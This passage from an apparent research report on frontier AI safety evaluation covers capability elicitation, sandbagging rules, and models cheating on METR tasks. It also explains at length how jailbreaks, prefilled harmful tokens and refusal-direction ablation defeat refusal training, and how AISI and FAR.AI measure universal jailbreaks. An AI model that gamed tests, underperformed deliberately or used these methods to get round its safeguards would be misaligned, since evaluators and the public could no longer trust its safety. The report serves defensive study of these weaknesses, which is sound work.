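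The bigger weakness is that the 1% bound applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the evaluator used. More tries with the same setup reduce only the error due to luck. For example, an evaluator could not have predicted the 71% from a confidence interval around GPT-4 Turbo's 5%.

### Whether evaluations give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because no principled test can show whether elicitation has brought out the model's best performance. They regard this as a fundamental limit of judging models by their observed behaviour, which more thorough testing would not remove.

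As a claim about proof this seems right, because an evaluator can try only some of the feasible methods. But developers and regulators act on probabilities, and a failed search can change a probability a good deal. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the evaluators would find it with probability $d$ if it were there. After they fail, the chance is

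$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

With $d = 0.9$, the chance falls to about 2%. With $d = 0.3$, it falls only to about 15%.

The disagreement is largely over whether anyone can know $d$. Researchers can estimate it with experiments like those on password-locked models, although naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than planted ones. Clymer recommends such experiments but adds that researchers cannot run them on an ability they do not know how to make a model display.

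Barnett and Thiergart leave some room for the inability argument too. They accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators reliably elicited more capability from it than attackers did. That would give an upper bound on what particular attackers could do with the model within a particular period, but not on the model's full abilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

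In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

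The effect of retraining depended heavily on what had limited the model before. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, where the released model had never refused, retraining made little difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in either field.

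The comparison with o3 is fairly robust, because gpt-oss received specialised training and o3 did not. But it shows only that gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 or less capable. If OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below High, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss too. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

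The evidence for an absolute limit is weaker. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Even if these five were a random sample of similar networks, five failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on such networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the cyber failures to general faults such as poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early. A better scaffold might fix some of these faults, and they say their simple scaffolds may have under-elicited the model. They also mention their small training sets and the possibility that an attacker could train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

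An attacker might also succeed by having the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the curve of results on professional-level hacking exercises that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to reach a 75% success rate. They think this many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. So the result could support a claim of inability for stealthy attacks on live systems, but not for searches of published code.

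The study is good evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. It cannot cover later methods, which attackers could still use on the model because OpenAI cannot recall it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Wallace and colleagues worked hard on elicitation but mostly had to use written questions as proxies for biological risk. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a real laboratory instead. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet without AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers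 switched off.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

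The other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

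The trial partly measured elicitation, because the novices had to get help from the models themselves. They had four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. The models also often gave wrong answers on a task involving genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A more practised user, a specialised biology tool or a 2026 model might do better.

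The trial still matters for the inability argument because the same models had done very well on written biology tests. Proxies like these can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. The results suggest that mid-2025 models did not make novices likely to succeed in the laboratory within eight weeks, though they may have doubled a small chance of success.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR defines its time horizons as AISI does, but with a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

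A run in which the model cheats is hard to score because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model couldn't, and lowers the estimate of its ability. Counting it as a success raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes the model would have done about as well on that task as on the others, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

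The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been safely below or well above it depending on the scoring rule. A developer claiming a limit should use the rule least favourable to that claim, which in this case gives no usable limit. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher values mainly indicate that the test lacks hard enough problems.

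### What frameworks and the EU Code require

The most detailed published rules on elicitation are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers don't have to follow the code, since they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

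The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically, so that evaluators can measure the full range of what it can likely attain. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. The clauses on elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, deal with most of the premises of the inability argument:

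| Premise | What signatories of the code must do |
|---|---|
| The tasks stand for the harm | Ensure that results are a valid guide to behaviour outside the test |
| Evaluators match the attackers | Elicit at least as well as the relevant misusers could, with the tools the model will have in normal use |
| The model is not holding back | Use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging |
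| Methods will not improve | Monitor the model after release, and state the foreseeable conditions in which the case for releasing it would no longer hold |
| A margin covers the rest | Include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements |

Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the developer cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

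These rules leave the developer a lot of discretion. The developer decides which misusers are relevant, and the code gives no figure for the margin. The developer also doesn't need outside evaluators if a model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that would raise the risk. This exemption saves effort, but any mistake made with the reference model carries over to the new one, much as in the comparison of gpt-oss with o3.

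Developers differ widely in what they publish about their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight of them with the code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry reads "Not Mentioned". Those five may have used such methods without reporting them, but outsiders cannot give much weight to a failed test when they do not know what the testers tried.

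In their frameworks, developers set thresholds and commit to testing for them. The cyber thresholds of the Frontier Model Forum's members typically cover both help to attackers with little skill and attacks that a model could carry out from start to finish on its own. Several require the help to be "significant", a word with no agreed meaning. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a more measurable threshold, which a model reaches if, after elicitation, it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

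### When a developer cannot show a limit

For biology, METR's template reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that a model is over the threshold if its scores on biology tests are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all decided, as a precaution, to treat them as possibly over it. The presumption holds unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The trial by Hong and colleagues was such a study, and its participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models. But the trial had so little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds that its negative result is a weak reason to drop the precaution.

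OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a Critical rating, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed on 1 September.

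When a developer treats a model as dangerous by default, legitimate users lose access to useful help. Applying the rule to every uncertain case will also restrict some models that could never have done the harm. But wrongly treating a model as safe could do much more harm if it might enable a major attack, so the precaution is easier to defend at the Critical level than at lower ones. The precaution also reduces the damage if the tests underestimated the model. By the time OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, the case for release depended on safeguards and restricted access, which require separate evidence that attackers cannot get past them.

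## What jailbreaks reveal about safety training

A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to rely on safeguards, and refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. Much of what researchers know about how refusal training works comes from studying the attacks that defeat it. They have several explanations for why it fails, and each suggests a different defence.

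### What counts as a jailbreak

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who uses only the text they send to get help the model would otherwise withhold. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters or change the developer's standing instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also excludes attacks that alter the parameters or the training data.

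In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. An assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the user's files. The user asked for nothing improper, and forwarding the files would be fine at the user's request, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this. A fine-tuning attack changes the model's parameters, so the attacker ends up with a different model from the one the developer released. A policy dispute involves no attack. If a developer permits violent fiction and a critic objects to a story, the safeguards have worked as intended and the critic disagrees with the policy.

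Borderline requests are harder to classify. Suppose a cautious classifier blocks a biology teacher's question about how vaccines train the immune system, but she rewords it and gets a textbook answer. Maple and colleagues would not count this as a successful jailbreak, because their benchmark requires an answer that violates a published safety standard. Under the definition used here, whether it counts depends on what the developer meant to withhold. If the developer wanted to block only help with weapons, the teacher just got around a classifier mistake. If the developer had chosen to block almost all biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, she defeated a deliberate restriction, which makes it a jailbreak, though a harmless one. A tester should then check whether the same rewording works on a request that the policy clearly forbids, since that would be a flaw worth fixing.

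### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. Wei and colleagues argue that these objectives can conflict, and that an attacker can exploit the conflict with instructions that look harmless but make a refusal difficult to write. The model is then more likely to answer, because it was trained to follow instructions and to continue text naturally.

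If this is right, an attack should depend on its particular instructions and fail when they are neutral or reversed. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. An attack that steered the opening of the answer got GPT-4 to comply with 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the opening was neutral. Those figures represent seven requests and two, so luck could explain the difference. The difference was clearer for an attack that restricted how the model could phrase a refusal, which worked on 25% of requests, compared with none for the reversed version.

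Combining simple attacks was far more effective. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and another succeeded on 84% with Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the best success rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude v1.3. These models date from early 2023, so the figures are out of date. Wei and colleagues didn't know exactly how the companies had trained the models, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

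More recently, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used in the unlearning experiments, as open-ended questions and gave both versions to two small open models. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, and the instruction to answer with a letter caused the difference. The refusal signal built up gradually through the model's layers when the question was open-ended, but stayed near zero when it was multiple-choice, where the model settled on a letter partway through.

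Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled ten of the components that drove the choice of letter in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability that the model would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. The increase was small, and weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B. Still, it suggests that an ordinary formatting instruction can suppress a refusal, as competing objectives would predict.

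Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models or more data would remove the conflict, because it comes from what the developer trains the model to do. They suggested building human values into pretraining instead of adding safety afterwards.

### Requests that safety training does not cover

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore learn to understand a rare language or an encoding without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. If this explanation is right, a disguised request will work only on a model capable enough to understand it.

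Their results fit this prediction. When they encoded the harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so greater ability did not make models easier to attack in every way.

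One defence is to extend safety training to more kinds of input. Another is to make the safeguards as capable as the model, because a filter that cannot decode an encoding cannot detect a harmful request written in it. Training against known attacks has a more limited effect. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, yet for each of the study's 32 requests, at least one of its 28 attacks succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless request phrased as role-play, so it had apparently learned to recognise the form of the attack rather than the harm.

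The same problem may affect newer systems. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models, and three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers with known jailbreaks than without them. One possible reason the researchers list is that the models refused prompts because of their form. A model that does this would look robust on a benchmark of known attacks, but it would also refuse harmless requests and remain vulnerable to unfamiliar techniques.

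More capable models may better understand what an attacker is doing, and in a competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, they tended to be slightly harder to attack. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI attributes the large improvements to targeted work by developers. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Classifiers account for part of that difference, so training alone does not explain it, but the difference fits the idea that protection extends mainly to the areas a developer has worked on.

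These explanations remain incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by mapping the kinds of language that a model's training covers, but says the specific reasons for many failures are not well understood.

### Refusals in the first few words

A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two such phrases in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes these opening words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was.

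The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token, $h_1$, multiplied by the probability of the remainder once that token is in place:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues after starting. Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first probability. The model then appears safe in ordinary tests, although it would probably continue a harmful answer that had already begun.

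This explanation predicts that even a model without safety training will look safe if its answer starts with a refusal. Qi and colleagues confirmed this with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they supplied the opening of a refusal, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The explanation also predicts that the safety-trained version will fail once a harmful answer is under way. It continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

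Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not normally start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model produces, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

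| Type of attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already written | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already written | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. If safety and helpfulness were in constant conflict, such a large improvement in safety would be expected to reduce helpfulness more. Much of the original weakness was probably a gap in the training examples. Filling that gap did not fully protect the model, though, since the optimised attack still worked on nearly a fifth of the instructions.

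The shallowness of refusals may also explain why fine-tuning removes them so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's output changed most in the first few tokens. In a separate experiment, a training method that limited how much the first five tokens could change kept the share at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this method, but someone who has downloaded the model's parameters can fine-tune without it.

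Later models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 harmful tokens were enough to reduce refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on one standard test, even for recent models such as gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. In Google's Gemma 2, extra training like Qi and colleagues' moved the weak point further into the answer without removing it. After 500 tokens, the version with this training refused in 47–61% of cases, compared with about 1% or less for the original.

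Reasoning models might do better because they can consider a request at length before they answer, but the evidence so far is thin. Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-oss and a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and both failed when given the start of a harmful answer. However, supplying the start may skip the stage at which the model would have reasoned about the request. The results are therefore little guide to how well reasoning protects a model from a user who can only send messages.

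In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found that periodically inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn often made the model reconsider and refuse. With Claude Sonnet 4, this restored the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. On the open models, a simple probe that read the model's internal state at this marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Used as a safeguard, the probe blocked nearly all harmful continuations of up to 2,500 tokens.

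Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safety knowledge that the model has but does not act on. The probe worked almost perfectly on the DeepSeek model, which often failed to refuse even when they inserted the marker. But hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer, the subject is obvious from the text, and any competent language model might represent it internally. The probe could therefore be detecting a dangerous topic rather than a disposition to refuse, though it would still be a useful safeguard.

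Developers can also extend ordinary safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one that teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer 2.7 times as strongly on average as the standard method, and made the models more resistant to harmful openings.

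### One direction for refusal, or several

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction can correspond to a concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They subtracted the model's average internal state on harmless instructions from its average state on harmful ones.

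If this direction controls refusal, erasing it should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Both happened in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga after the direction was added, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction raised Qwen 72B's rate of compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 8.5% to 78.0%.

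Erasing the direction was less effective in Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter version then complied with 79.9% of the requests when it had no standing instructions from the developer, but with only 22.6% when it had its default safety instructions. Something other than this direction apparently helped those models refuse.

Refusal training seems to offer little protection once someone has a model's parameters. Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They also studied a text-only attack on one small model, and found that an optimised string that defeated refusals also suppressed the refusal direction. They tested only one such string, and caution that their findings may not apply to larger proprietary models.

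In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

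However, strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A developer cannot make a model safer just by strengthening them, because legitimate users would also get less help.

A model may also represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This supports defences that monitor internal signs of harm instead of relying on the model to refuse.

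### Why attacks transfer between models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text optimised to get past some models' refusals could also work on others. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a downloadable model and then use it on a commercial one whose parameters were secret. Attacks plausibly transfer because developers train on similar text with similar methods, so their models have similar weaknesses.

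A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. In Wei and colleagues' tests, combinations of simple attacks worked well on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but the most successful role-play attack worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Models seem more likely to share general weaknesses than to be vulnerable to the same specific attacks. Arditi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear how well attacks optimised on open models transferred to closed ones.

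The benchmark by Maple and colleagues is more recent. Applying 11 known attacks to the eight open models raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points, and the larger ones were much less affected. These figures are uncertain because there were few models and the automatic judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Developers may also have trained their models against published attacks. A defender should therefore test every attack that has worked on a similar model, but passing those tests is only weak evidence that a model can resist unpublished attacks.

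### More examples and more attempts

Two results from 2024 showed that jailbreak success can rise predictably with effort. Anil and colleagues found that attacks built on examples became more effective as the prompt included more examples. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern for repeated attempts with small variations.

Examples in a prompt influence a model whether they demonstrate algebra or compliance with harmful requests. Safety training has to outweigh that influence, which is another case of competing objectives. The influence gets stronger as the prompt gets longer, so a longer context window can introduce a weakness as well as a useful feature.

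The effect of repeated attempts follows from the formula for repeated sampling, applied to requests of varying difficulty. Suppose that an attack has a 10% chance per try on half of a set of requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. If the tries are independent, the average success rate is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^k + 0.999^k)$$

after $k$ tries. It is about 5% after one try, 33% after ten, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. The easy requests fall first and the harder ones follow, so the overall rate keeps climbing for a long time. A model that resists 95% of single attempts in this example offers little protection against someone who can automate a thousand.

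Making each jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed delays an attacker who can keep trying, but does not stop them. If a developer cut the success rate per attempt to a tenth, the attacker would need roughly ten times as many tries. Detecting the repeated failures and suspending the account may be more effective, but refusal training cannot do this. Evaluators should report how the success rate changes with the number of tries, because a model with a given single-attempt rate could be fairly safe or could fail within minutes of repeated attempts.

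### What a jailbreak shows about ability

When a jailbreak produces a correct and detailed answer that the attacker's prompt did not supply, the model must already have had the ability to give it, even when it refused. Arditi and colleagues' experiment shows this particularly clearly, because their method used no examples of harmful answers and so could not have taught the models any. It also left most other abilities nearly unchanged. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU exam questions without its refusal direction and 79.9% with it, although removing the direction lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions by about two points.

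Epifantsev and colleagues found the same separation without attacking the models. They grouped the WMDP questions by how often a model refused the open-ended version, and the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version was about the same in every group. Picking the right option from four is easier than producing the answer unaided, so this shows that the models had relevant knowledge but not that they could have given useful instructions.

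Many jailbreak studies do not establish even that much, because they count an attack as successful whenever the model stops refusing. Wei and colleagues counted on-topic answers as successes without checking their accuracy. Maple and colleagues cite StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark paper, which argued that such scoring exaggerates success when an answer contains little useful information.

Suppose a model refuses the silver chloride problem, and a jailbreak gets it to answer. It writes a confident page of working but arrives at 0.054 moles instead of the correct 0.048. The jailbreak has defeated the refusal, but the wrong answer doesn't show whether the model can solve the problem, because the unusual prompt may have disrupted its reasoning. To check for this, an evaluator could give the model equally difficult problems that it does not refuse, with and without the jailbreak. If the model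 solves them only without the jailbreak, the jailbreak probably caused the error.

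## Measuring safeguards by attacking them

One jailbroken answer is rarely enough for a dangerous project. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker gains little from a technique that works only occasionally. Suppose a technique gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step, and a single block ends the attempt. A 50-step attempt would then succeed about once in 200 tries ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$).

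Evaluators therefore look mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who has one can use a protected model almost as if it were a helpful-only model, at least in that domain. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. It aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, and testing whether it has succeeded means measuring that effort.

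### What a 1% success rate can mean

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attack techniques on each of 100 harmful requests, and 1% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. One technique might work on every request while the other 99 always fail. Once somebody posts that technique online, anyone could use it to get answers to all 100 requests. Alternatively, the 100 successes might be scattered at random across techniques and requests. An attacker who needs 30 answers would then have to make about 3,000 attempts. If the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker would also need about 300 accounts.

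The average is 1% in both cases, but only the product with scattered failures is well protected. A fully reliable technique is a smaller threat if it takes months of specialist work to discover than if it is on the first page of a web search. The success rate does not show how much work the attacker had to do, so evaluators measure that separately. AISI counts hours of expert time, FAR.AI estimates a price in dollars, and OpenAI reports how much computation its automated search used.

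### AISI's record

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort required to break safeguards was rising for some models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique against the earlier system, and it worked on 98% of requests. The later system required more than seven hours and a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%. Expert time rose roughly 40-fold, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

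The comparison covers only two systems, and the ten-minute figure mostly shows that the earlier developer had not blocked an attack that was already public. Davies, who leads this work at AISI, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". He also says his team has built more sophisticated attacks each time developers have improved their defences. If the team had become better at attacking by the later test, the 40-fold figure understates how much the defences improved.

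Other comparisons show uneven progress. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 30 minutes for one recent model and about five hours for another. A model with downloadable parameters took about 20 minutes. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the tests do not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

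In 2026 AISI needed about six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the new ones block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, so the new safeguards were evidently not ten times as hard for experts to get past. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

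There is less independent evidence on newer models. As of late November 2026, the blog of AISI's red team listed no jailbreak test of a later model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate does not show how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

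*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI disabled the safeguards for these tests, so the results show which abilities the safeguards need to block, but not how well they block them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so for an attacker with a comparable target, getting past the safeguards could cost more than running the model. Real targets may be harder, though, since nobody was defending the simulated network.

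### FAR.AI's leaderboard

To compare developers, evaluators have to run the same attacks on every developer's models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for FAR.AI in June and July 2026, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

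The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks first. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24, before they tried it on all 72. They counted it as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). Three automatic graders had to agree on each success. They checked whether the answer complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful content that the researchers expected.

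| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not a market price. An attacker without the software would have to build something similar or work by hand. An experienced attacker might need to search much less, since 77% of the expert-designed attacks were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The red-teamer who designed the expert attacks had not adapted them to any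 particular model.

The counts for the weaker models are more likely to be too low than too high. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The misses were probably uneven, because many attacks did pass, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct.

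The results also show that a developer can fix weaknesses in one domain and leave them in others. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on the older Grok 4.3 and none that worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol don't prove that no universal jailbreaks exist. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures among randomly chosen attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the more than 100 million possible combinations would include some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. They would still be rare enough to make a random search expensive, as the $14,000 figure indicates.

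### How AISI broke a model that passed

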